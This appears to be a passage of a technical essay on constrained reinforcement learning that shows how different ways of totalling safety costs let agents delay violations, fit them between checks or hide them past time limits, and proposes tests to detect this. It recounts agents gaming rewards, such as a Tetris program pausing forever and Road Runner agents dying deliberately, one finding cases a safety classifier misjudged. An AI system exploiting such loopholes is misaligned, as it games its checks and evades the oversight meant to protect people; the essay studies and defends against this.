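| Only the average of $W^2$ | $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[W^2]/\varepsilon}$ | 20 |
| Large values are about as rare as under a bell curve | $\mathbb{E}[W] + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 2.7 |
| $W$ never exceeds 2 | 2 | 2 |

Knowing little about the disturbance can therefore make the allowance about seven times larger, which may leave no treatment plan that satisfies the condition.

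In the sepsis experiments, Wang and colleagues used a constant margin instead of this formula, because a margin that depended on the time to the next intervention made training unstable. The limit on blood lactate was 8.5 mmol/L, but with eight interventions they trained the constrained agents with a limit of 2.9 mmol/L. The table compares agents that choose when to intervene with agents that intervene at equal intervals, for eight interventions. PCPO is a variant of CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. SAC, like TRPO, ignores constraints.

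| Algorithm | Safe runs, chosen times | Safe runs, equal intervals | Lactate, chosen times | Lactate, equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 100% | 0.6% | 6.23 | 8.53 |
| PCPO | 99.6% | 4.6% | 5.83 | 7.85 |
| SAC | 25.8% | 0% | 6.60 | 8.24 |
| TRPO | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.75 | 8.54 |

A margin of 5.6 mmol/L wasn't enough by itself, since the constrained agents with equal intervals still broke the real limit of 8.5 in at least 95% of runs. The successful agents didn't keep to the stricter limit of 2.9 either, as their average lactate was well above it. Choosing the times made the larger difference in this simulator. But that advantage depends on the patient model. In a second simulator based on groups of similar patients, the PCPO and TRPO agents all stayed below 8.5 with either kind of timing.

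The safety figures also leave out the first 20 hours of a 96-hour treatment, although the theorem covers the whole treatment. Wang and colleagues trained one policy per method, so the results don't show how much safety would vary across training runs. They acknowledge that a lactate limit of 8.5 is permissive, since clinicians associate levels above 4 with a much higher risk of death.

### Adding up violation continuously

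Another approach measures the violation itself over continuous time. It adds a variable $y$ to the state, which starts at zero and grows whenever the safety margin is negative:

$$\dot y = \max\{0, -h\}^2$$

Since $y$ never decreases, it is still zero at the end only if the margin was never negative along the path. In trajectory optimisation, where a computer uses a model to plan a whole path in advance, the designer can require $y$ to end at zero. This enforces the constraint at every moment of the planned path without an extra margin.

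Many solvers have trouble with the exact requirement because they adjust the plan according to how each constraint responds to small changes, and when a plan has a safety margin, small changes don't affect $y$. A practical version therefore allows $y$ to reach a tolerance, which has to be very small. When the robot crosses the 0.15 m hazard strip at 2 m/s, $y$ grows by only 0.00014, so a tolerance of 0.001 would permit seven crossings.

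The computer also calculates $y$ from a finite number of points. A fourth-order method that takes one 0.1-second step evaluates the start, middle and end of the step. It would detect a crossing of the 0.15 m strip, but it could miss a strip 0.05 m wide.

A reinforcement learning designer can use the same idea by limiting the total time the agent spends in violation. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, a limit of 25 violating steps becomes a limit of 2.5 seconds. Each crossing of the strip takes 0.075 seconds and counts toward the limit even if it falls between checks, so the robot could cross at most 33 times.

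### Where the bounds come from

Tightening a constraint guarantees safety between checks only if nothing changes faster than the designer assumed. A robot's top speed is usually known, but the designer has to guess how fast people will move. A margin of 0.175 m is enough for a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, but someone running towards it at 5 m/s would require 0.35 m.

Estimating the limit from data can reintroduce the original problem of missing changes between checks. Wang and colleagues propose learning how far a patient's condition moves between interventions, but they measure only the difference between the start and end of each interval. If lactate rises by 1.5 mmol/L and falls back before the next measurement, the recorded change is zero. They acknowledge that the largest change within the interval would be a better measure, but finding it requires recordings more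 frequent than the checks.

Overestimating the limit is safer but reduces performance. With a margin of 0.2 m on each side, even a robot of negligible width can't pass through a gap of 0.3 m. If the margin depended on speed, the robot could get through by slowing to 1.5 m/s. It could also keep its speed and check every 0.02 seconds, which reduces the margin to 0.04 m. More frequent checks need faster sensors and computers, though, and the margin never reaches zero.

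Even a method described as provably safe may depend on an unstated sampling rate. The proof from Yun and colleagues covers the system as sampled at control steps, and they note that safety between steps also requires sufficiently regular dynamics and a fast enough control rate. Their method also checks the backup policy's predicted path at a finite set of times, so the spacing of those times matters. Anyone who uses the method on a new robot has to work out whether the control steps and the checked times are close enough together for that robot's speed and surroundings.

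## What each way of adding up cost forgives

Frequent checks record the robot's costs more fully, but the constraint still depends on how the designer adds them up. Almost every method gives too little weight to some pattern of harm. A discounted total underweights late violations, and the alternatives usually underweight some other pattern.

The table below applies each kind of limit to the delivery robot.

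| What the designer limits | What stays cheap | Behaviour within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total, at most 2.5 | Late violations | 633 violations at the end of every episode |
| Undiscounted total, at most 25 | Bursts | 25 violations in a row in every episode |
| Long-run average, at most 2.5% of steps | Any finite number of violations | A million violations, then none |
| Expected highest cost, or probability of any violation, at most 5% | Repeats after the first violation | 1,000 violations in one episode out of 20 |
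| Expected cost at each step, at most 0.025 | Rare bad episodes | 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40 |
| Cost at every step of every episode, at most 0 | Nothing | No violations, which may be impossible |

Wachi and colleagues sort the common constraints into seven formulations. Four limit an average or a probability across episodes: the expected total cost, the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the expected cost at each step. The other three must hold in every episode. One limits the total cost, and two limit the cost of each step, either to a fixed amount or to an amount that changes over time.

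Counting visits to unsafe states is a special case of adding up costs. Wachi and colleagues also treat a limit on the total as a special case of per-step limits that can change, because the remaining budget can serve as the limit at each step.

A designer can't replace a budget with per-step limits fixed in advance, because the remaining budget depends on past costs. Suppose a task has two steps and a total budget of 1. The budget permits a cost of 1 at either step but not at both. Fixed limits would have to be at least 1 at each step to permit this, so they would also permit a total cost of 2.

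Fixed per-step limits are often stricter than a budget in practice because, as Zuo and colleagues note, a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another. The limits may also rule out every policy. Suppose the expected cost at each step must be at most 0.025, but at step 300 the robot has to cross a junction where a 10% chance of a violation is unavoidable. Its expected total could be as low as 0.1, far below a budget of 25, yet no policy meets the limit at step 300. Zuo and colleagues therefore have to assume that a safe policy exists from the starting state.

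*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by calculating a cost limit for each action from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. If the limit were simply the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, it would start at 0.025, forbid every violation until the last 25 steps, and then permit one on each of those steps.

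Surveys disagree about whether per-step limits are easier to work with than limits on totals. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier, in theory and in practice, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes them as significantly harder. Both views are reasonable, because a per-step limit is easy to enforce if the agent always has a safe action and knows which one it is, but much harder to guarantee if the agent is still learning and chance can push it over the limit.

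### From a count to a probability

If a single violation could injure someone, the designer may care more about the probability of any violation than about the number of violations. The expected undiscounted count is an upper bound on that probability, because every episode with a violation has a count of at least 1. Wachi and colleagues state this result for per-step limits, but their proof shows it for the undiscounted count.

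A discounted count gives a much weaker bound. Any violation up to step $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so

$$P(\text{any violation by step } T) \le \gamma^{-T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a discounted cost of 0.01, the bound on the probability of a violation is 0.027 for $T = 100$. For $T = 1{,}000$ it is 232, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The bound first exceeds 1 at step 459. A better proof could not bring it below 1 there, because a robot that is certain to commit its only violation at step 459 has a discounted cost just below 0.01.

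*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) calculates how small a discounted budget must be to guarantee safety up to a chosen step. To keep the probability of any violation by step $T$ below $\delta$, the budget must be $\gamma^T \delta$. For a 5% limit over 1,000 steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is about 0.000002. The constraint therefore limits the probability of a violation at step 0 to about two in a million in order to keep the probability at step 1,000 below 5%. With an undiscounted count, the budget is 0.05 and the guarantee covers the whole episode.

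Even the undiscounted count can be too strict. Suppose the robot gets stuck in a crowd in 1% of episodes and commits 20 violations each time. The probability of any violation is 1%, but the expected count is 0.2, so the policy exceeds a budget of 0.05. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves bounds on the difference between the best rewards available when limiting the probability of any violation and when limiting the expected count. The difference can be large, because a policy with a 5% chance of any violation in 1,000 steps can have an expected count anywhere from 0.05 to 50.

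Limiting the probability directly avoids this problem but can stall learning. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that it tended to do so when they trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they suggest that the signal may be too sparse. They used a discounted total instead, because it worked better in practice, and designed the cost to encourage the robots to stay well inside the safe region.

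They also calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the designer accepts a probability $\delta$ of any violation in $N$ steps and converts it into a discounted budget by assuming that the risk is spread evenly. The guaranteed limit on the probability is then $\delta$ multiplied by

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^N}{N(1-\gamma)\gamma^{N-1}}$$

The drone's episodes lasted 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, $\kappa$ is then 1.7, so a target of 5% becomes a guarantee of 8.6%. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\kappa$ is about 2,300 and the same target gives no guarantee.

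Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the trained robots were much safer than their guarantees required. On a squatting task, their method was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed about as well. Ordinary PPO with a suitably weighted safety penalty did equally well, but they had no way to choose the weight in advance.

### Limiting the worst moment

A limit on the highest cost suits tasks where one severe event matters more than many mild ones. If a near miss costs 1 and a collision costs 20, then 24 near misses have a higher total cost than one collision. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* objects to totals for this reason and limits the peak instead.

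But once the robot has reached its highest cost, it can repeat the same harm at no extra cost. The algorithms in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) make this explicit by training a network to predict how far future costs will exceed the highest cost so far. If every violation costs 1, the correct prediction after the first is zero, however many more follow. When costs are only 0 or 1, the expected highest cost also equals the probability of at least one violation, so the two share a row in the table.

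A Lagrange multiplier is less reliable for a peak limit than for a limit on total cost. With a total, under mild conditions, the right multiplier recovers the best reward available within the budget. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that this can fail for a peak limit, even with only two states. The peak depends on which states the agent can reach, while a total depends on how often it visits them. The paper's algorithm therefore switches between reducing the predicted peak when it is too high and improving the reward when it isn't. In finite episodes, the designer can calculate the peak with a discount factor of 1, which avoids the blind spot in discounted safety values.

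An agent that does well under one criterion may do badly under another. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* took methods based on surviving each step and tested them on tasks that set a budget for total cost. The methods reduced cost substantially overall, but on a driving task called CarButton, a version with a fixed penalty either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward.

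### Long-run averages

For a robot that never stops, a designer can limit the average cost per step:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right]$$

Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, multiplies the discounted total by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same per-step scale as the long-run average. The long-run average gives no weight to any finite number of violations, and it can be zero even when violations never stop, if they become rare enough. For example, a robot that violates the constraint at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a long-run average cost of zero.

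A discounted total can approximate the average if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, calculate how close. They use a bound $B$ on the time the system takes to settle into the states it will keep revisiting, and a bound $H$ on how much the starting state can change the total relative to the long-run average. For an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, they set

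$$1-\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{16(B+H)}$$

Suppose $B+H$ is 100 and the designer will accept an error of half a percentage point in the violation rate. The discount factor is then about 0.999997, which gives an effective horizon of 320,000 steps instead of the usual 100.

Meeting the limit exactly, rather than allowing a small excess, requires about $1/\zeta^2$ times as much data, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the safest policy's average cost. If the limit is 2.5% and the safest policy averages 1.5%, it requires 10,000 times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wei and colleagues also assume that the algorithm can sample the outcome of any action in any state, which is possible in some simulators but not on a real street.

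One algorithm produces a collection of policies. The agent picks one at random at the start and follows it forever. The cost averaged over this random choice can be within the limit even if some of the policies exceed it. If a robot picks one of those, pedestrians on its route might face too many violations for as long as it operates.

### What the designer gives up without discounting

Removing the discount makes learning harder, partly because the Bellman update may no longer be a contraction. Wei and colleagues cite this as an obstacle to extending earlier results from discounted costs to average costs. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that the problem remains when the designer also wants protection against errors in the model of the environment. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor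 Critic Algorithm* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of policies, the error still shrinks without the discount, in proportion to about $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

Working backwards from the last step of a finite episode avoids the contraction problem. But the agent then has to keep track of time, which makes it easier for it to learn to violate the constraint just before the episode ends.

Longer episodes also require more data. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the number of episodes needed grows with the cube of their length when small violations are allowed. If episodes are ten times as long, about 1,000 times as many are needed to keep the same absolute error in the total. If the permitted error grows in proportion to episode length, only about ten times as many are needed.

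Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes*, give the example of minimising the total duration of an epidemic, where discounting has no obvious meaning. Mathematicians can always convert discounted continuous-time problems into ones with discrete steps, but without a discount the conversion can fail if the system may leave some states at rates arbitrarily close to zero. Guo and Zhang prove that the undiscounted conversion works under certain continuity and compactness conditions.

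### An algorithm for finite episodes

*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical algorithm for undiscounted totals over a fixed number of steps. It updates the policy for each time step, from last to first. An extra penalty takes effect slightly before the cost reaches its limit, which reduces swings between too much and too little caution.

The experiments compared e-COP with seven other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, using five training runs of 500 episodes each. On five tasks, e-COP earned the highest average reward among algorithms whose average cost stayed within the limit. On each of the other three, a competing algorithm did better. CPO, developed by Achiam and colleagues, earned more than e-COP on three tasks but exceeded the cost limit on all of those three tasks. On one of them, its average cost was 35.1 against a limit of 25.

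This is good evidence for the algorithm as a whole, but it doesn't show how much removing the discount helped. The competing algorithms lacked e-COP's other changes too, and each used whichever discount factor worked best for it. The episodes lasted only 200 steps, so a violation on the last step would still have 14% of its full weight at a discount factor of 0.99. The reported costs are episode totals, so we can't tell from them whether the competing agents committed their violations late.

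More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents e-COP again and repeats the argument that a policy that isn't given the time step can be far from optimal in finite episodes. Mestres and colleagues also trained in finite episodes and could have used an undiscounted total, but they found that discounting worked better.

### Choosing a rule for each kind of harm

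An undiscounted count or a violation rate suits harm that ends when the behaviour stops, as when a robot briefly crowds a pedestrian and then moves away. If a burst of violations is worse than the same number spread out over time, the designer can add a limit over a shorter window, such as at most five violations in any 100 steps.

Wear on a machine and doses of a toxic substance add up over time. Here the designer can set an undiscounted budget for each robot or patient and let the agent observe what remains, as Sauté RL does. If the body clears 1% of the substance per step, the amount present at step $T$ is

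$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} 0.99^{\,T-t} c_t$$

This sum weights recent doses most heavily, whereas a discounted cost favors the earliest, which makes it the wrong way to model harm that fades. The designer can instead include the current amount in the state and limit its peak, so that a large dose counts equally whenever the patient receives it.

For irreversible harm, such as a serious injury, an undiscounted count with a budget far below 1 is a reasonable choice. A budget of 0.05 keeps the probability of any injury to 5% or less, and a second injury still counts against the budget. The budget may rule out some acceptable policies, but a limit on the probability alone would give the robot no reason to be careful after the first injury. If a safe action is always available, a limit on every step of every run is better.

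A robot that can cause several kinds of harm needs several constraints. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles immediate physical safety separately from cumulative resource use, and uses Lagrange multipliers only for the cumulative limits. Designers who want to combine immediate and cumulative constraints may have to write some of the code themselves, because Wachi and colleagues found in 2024 that the main open-source libraries mostly supported limits on total cost, either on average or in every run.

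## Whether trained agents do this, and how to test for it

Most of the failures described so far were derived by calculating the best policy under some constraint. Training may never reach that policy, because it adjusts a neural network in small steps from noisy data and usually stops well short of the optimum. Feinberg and Shwartz proved that an optimal policy eventually favours the total that is discounted most slowly, but their theorem doesn't predict what a network will have learned after ten million steps.

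Programs and agents that had only a score to maximise have exploited pauses, time limits and simulator steps. There is much less evidence that agents with a cost budget do the same.

### Documented cases

The best-known case is a game-playing program that Tom Murphy described in 2013. From recordings of a person playing Nintendo games, it picked out values in the console's memory that tended to rise as the player made progress. It then searched for button presses that raised those values. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, paused the game just before losing, and left it paused. The program had no cost constraint and searched ahead rather than learning a policy, but the pause resembles a temporal loophole because it kept the loss from ever affecting the score.

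*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve simulated creatures. In one, evolution selected creatures for how well they moved. Some sank into the floor between two time steps, before the simulator registered the collision, and the simulator then pushed them out with a force that gave them free energy. Again there was no cost constraint, and the creatures used the gap between steps to gain speed, not to hide harm. But a robot that touches a pillar between two cost evaluations avoids the cost through the same kind of gap.

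Hopper, the one-legged robot that Pardo and colleagues trained for distance, threw itself forward just before its time limit. Agents trained on the Atari game Road Runner learned to let themselves be killed at a precise moment on the first level, which sent them back to replay part of it, where points were easier to earn than on the second. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this with a classifier that learned from human judgements to block the fatal actions. It reduced the deaths but didn't eliminate them, partly because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. Their method is closer to safe reinforcement learning, but it still had no cost budget.

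Among agents that did have a budget, the clearest case is the double pendulum from Sootla and colleagues, where the competing agents offset high costs from some starting positions with low costs from others. Müller and colleagues also saw algorithms alternate between safe and unsafe policies during training. Both are examples of averaging across episodes, not of an agent choosing when to do harm within one.

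Agnihotri and colleagues say that discounted methods can break constraints in finite episodes by "prioritizing short-term constraint satisfaction over episodic goals", which plausibly describes the discounting loophole. But they say this in their introduction, and they report only episode totals for their experiments.

There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of a constrained agent that learned to delay its violations because of a discounted budget, or to fit them between two checks. This is weak evidence that agents don't do this, because few benchmark tasks make a violation more rewarding later in the episode, so agents have little reason to wait. Papers also rarely publish cost by time step, so readers couldn't see when violations happened. The most widely used training code also happens to block one version of the loophole.

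### What the standard benchmarks report

Most later work follows Ray and colleagues, who report the average reward per episode, the average undiscounted cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means the average cost per training episode was within the limit. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low rate despite harm early in training. Their graphs show how cost changes over training, but not within an episode.

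The published number is therefore undiscounted, but the training code uses both undiscounted and discounted costs. OmniSafe and SafePO adjust the Lagrange multiplier using the undiscounted cost per episode. For the policy update, OmniSafe uses discounted estimates of how much each action raises later cost, with the same discount factor it uses for reward.

Recent papers mostly keep this arrangement. One baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) updates its multiplier from the actual episode cost, with a budget of 25. Its cost critic has a theoretical range of 0 to 100, the range that a discount factor of 0.99 gives when each step costs at most 1. So the budget and the critic are on different scales, but the algorithm never compares them directly.

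*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) gives a reason for adjusting the multiplier using real episode costs. Earlier work had used the critic's average prediction over stored states, but learned predictions can be biased. A biased critic would distort both the agent's estimate of which actions are costly and the weight it puts on cost.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) is an exception, as it sets the cost discount factor to 1 for its two Lagrangian baselines. An episode's cost is 1 if it contains a failure and 0 otherwise. One baseline adjusts its multiplier using the share of finished episodes that failed. The other adjusts it using the critic's prediction at fresh starting states, so an error in the critic could still make the multiplier too low.

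### What this practice catches

If the algorithm updates the multiplier from undiscounted costs, the delivery robot can no longer satisfy the constraint by committing 633 late violations instead of two early ones. The algorithm would record a cost of 633, far above the limit of 25, and keep raising the multiplier. Algorithms that compare a discounted prediction with a discounted budget lack this protection.

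The discount in the policy update still shrinks harm that comes long after its cause, because it restarts at every action. Ji and colleagues estimate the effect of each action with generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique that adds up the critic's later surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma \eta)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the difference between the critic's prediction at step $t$ and its prediction one step later, including the cost just incurred. The extra factor $\eta$ reduces noise. SafePO sets $\eta$ to 0.95 and $\gamma$ to 0.99. If the critic doesn't yet predict a violation, the violation's weight in the estimate for an action $k$ steps earlier is $0.9405^k$, which is 0.54 after 10 steps and 0.015 after 69. Once the critic predicts the violation accurately, the weight at 69 steps rises to $0.99^{69}$,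 or about 0.5.

The multiplier can hold the total at 25, but even with an accurate critic the agent has an incentive to replace immediate violations with delayed ones. This does no harm if the designer cares only about the number of violations. But the delayed ones may be more serious, such as collisions that follow from a bad choice of route, and the episode total won't reveal the shift.

The average also doesn't show how cost varies between episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) also report the share of episodes that exceed the budget of 25 and the share that exceed four times the budget, which they call the catastrophe rate. They trained driving agents with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier in OmniSafe. On a simple task where a car must reach a goal, 20.8% of the baseline's episodes exceeded the budget and 13.2% exceeded 100. The average cost could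 be as low as 15 with those rates, so an agent could meet the constraint even if 13.2% of its episodes cost more than four times the budget.

On the hardest driving setting, the baseline's rates were 39.2% and 31.6%. These rates imply an average cost of at least 33, so the policy also failed the ordinary test, and no loophole is needed to explain the result.

An agent can also have a low cost because it did very little. Tetteh and Fleming tried to improve safety by adding scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description. On the hardest setting, the catastrophe rate fell to 19.4%, but 28.6% of the new agents' episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. On a separate racing track, no agent completed the first stage, and the agents with lower costs had mostly travelled shorter distances. Reporting cost per metre alongside cost per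 episode would distinguish agents that drove carefully from those that barely moved.

### Measuring how long violations last and when they happen

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker proposed a metric called the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, which is the length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. They use it to assess safety during training, whereas benchmarks have tended to look at the final policy. They applied it to algorithms that learn only from fresh data and to ones that reuse stored data. They also proposed a small task for testing algorithms quickly.

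The table applies the metric to the delivery robot, next to the usual average and the share of episodes over budget.

| Violations | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 40 steps | 25 | 0% | 1 |
| 25 in a row at the end of every episode | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 1,000 in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 633 in a row at the end of every episode | 633 | 100% | 633 |
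| Any number between checks or after the time limit | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The longest run separates the first two rows, which the other figures can't. It doesn't separate the second from the third, because one very long run in 40 episodes has the same average as a moderate run in each. It also doesn't show where in the episode the run occurs. A single clean step splits a run in two, so a robot that follows a pedestrian for 50 steps could halve its score by backing off once in the middle. The number of steps also depends on the control rate, so results are easier to compare in seconds.

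*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes three metrics that involve time, but only time in training. Violation frequency is the share of training epochs, after the first 30% of the training budget, in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from when the average rises above the limit until it is back within it. Reward preservation is how much of its reward the agent keeps during that recovery.

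These metrics show how a learning algorithm recovers from a mistake. For example, CSPO took an average of 2.3 epochs to recover on a humanoid running task when the cost was relatively insensitive to changes in the policy, and 6.2 when it was very sensitive. The metrics don't show when violations happen within an episode or how they are spread across episodes. A robot that commits exactly 25 violations in the last 25 steps of every episode has a violation frequency of zero. So does an algorithm whose epochs each contain ten episodes with no violations and ten with 50.

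The method of Low and colleagues can locate violations within an episode, even without a cost function. A person labels the first part of a recording as acceptable or not. If a recording is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, it first became unacceptable between steps 21 and 40. From many such labels, a network learns to estimate the probability that the recording is still acceptable after each step, and a sharp fall in that probability points to the step responsible. The method assumes that an unacceptable recording can never become acceptable again, so it identifies the first breach of the limit better than any later ones. If the limit allows 25 violations in total, the first breach is the 26th violation.

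When a simulator already returns a cost at every step, a tester can find out when violations happen just by saving the costs before adding them up.

### Plot cost against time step

The following tests use a fixed, trained policy, except where they call for new training. The tester should repeat them on several independently trained policies, because chance differences can be large. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of agents with effectively the same settings, and the two sets' catastrophe rates differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

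The first test is to average the cost at each step over a few hundred episodes. If the delivery robot spreads its 25 violations evenly, each block of 100 steps contains 2.5 on average. With 200 episodes, the standard error of each block's average is about 0.1 if violations are independent, and larger if they come in bursts. A rise from 2.5 to 5 in the last few blocks would be easy to see.

The tester should then compute each episode's total with and without the discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, evenly spread violations give an undiscounted total about 10 times the discounted one. A much higher ratio means that violations come late in the episode. If the discounted total is within its converted budget of 2.5 but the undiscounted total is well over its budget of 25, discounting is hiding the excess violations, whether or not it caused the agent to delay them.

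To find the cause, the tester can change the route so that the crowded streets come first. If the violations also move to the start, the robot isn't delaying them. A more direct test is to train a second robot with undiscounted cost and compare the two. If the second robot's violations are evenly spread and the first robot's are late, discounting is the likely cause.

Training code that restarts the discount at every action needs a different experiment, since its violations may show no pattern by time step. The tester could train the robot on shortcuts that offer the same reward and cause the same harm, but after 10, 100 or 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot counts harm 200 steps away at about 13% of its size. If it uses the shortcuts with later harm more often, it is underweighting delayed harm. The cause might be the discount or a critic that hasn't learned to predict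 that far ahead, and retraining with a discount factor of 0.999 would help to tell which.

A negative result means little unless the test could have detected delayed violations. To check this, the tester should train a robot with the same algorithm in a world where delaying violations earns more reward, such as one where shortcuts become more valuable during the day, and enforce a discounted cost budget from step 0. If that robot doesn't delay its violations either, the algorithm probably can't find the loophole, and a negative result elsewhere is weak evidence that the constraint has closed it.

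### Run past the training horizon

If training episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the tester can let the simulation continue to step 2,000 and compare the costs just before and after step 1,000. A burst of violations after that step suggests that the robot ends its episodes in dangerous states.

It could also mean that the robot is failing because the conditions are unfamiliar. It has never acted after step 1,000, and if it observes the remaining time, that number has now reached zero. A better version of the test hands control to a simple cautious controller, at the last training step in one run and at a random earlier step in another. Because the same controller takes over in both cases, more violations after the later handover mean that the trained policy leaves the robot in more dangerous states at the end. If the robot observes the remaining time, the tester can also change that value in the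 middle of an episode. If the robot starts taking risks as soon as the value nears zero, it has learned to use the deadline.

When episodes end early, evaluators also need to divide all violations by all the steps the robot operated. Ending an episode early lowers the cost per episode by leaving fewer steps for violations, but it doesn't lower this rate in the same way. A low cost per episode, a high cost per operating step and many short episodes together indicate that early termination is hiding violations.

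### Refine the time step

A tester can find violations hidden between control steps by evaluating the cost at every physics step while the robot continues to act at its usual rate. Random timing alone will hide some violations. In the earlier example of a robot crossing a 0.15 m strip at 2 m/s, it hides 25% of crossings, or an average of 50 out of 200, with a standard deviation of about 6. If 100 were hidden, the robot's timing would almost certainly not be random.

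Another test is to shift the cost checks by half a control step without changing when the robot observes and acts. If the robot crosses the strip at random times, the shifted checks still record 75% of its crossings. If it has learned to cross between the original checks, the shifted checks record every crossing that the original ones missed, because during each of these crossings the robot is inside the strip halfway between two original checks.

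Evaluating the cost more often reveals harm that the simulator calculated but didn't record. The tester should separately shorten the physics step to find behaviour that depends on simulation errors, like that of the creatures that sank into the floor. If the robot's speed or reward collapses with the shorter step, the robot was probably exploiting such an error. Individual runs can diverge after a tiny change in physics, so the tester has to compare averages over many runs.

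### Re-pose the budget midway

For the last test, the tester saves the states the robot reaches at step 500 and measures its discounted cost from there as if a new episode had begun, against the same budget of 2.5. A robot that spreads its violations evenly scores about 2.5 from step 500, as it did from step 0. A robot that violates on every step from 367 onwards scores about 99. If the average over the saved states is within budget but a few kinds of state are far over it, the policy is relying on cautious behaviour in other states to offset them.

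A system that replans while running needs to be tested as a whole, because the fault may lie in the software around the policy. The tester lets it run normally and records the current plan's predicted cost and the cost incurred so far at each step. If every plan's predicted cost is within the budget but the accumulated cost exceeds it, the software may be resetting the budget each time it replans, or the predictions may be too low. The tester can then repeat the run with the remaining budget carried forward, and if the excess disappears, resetting was the cause.
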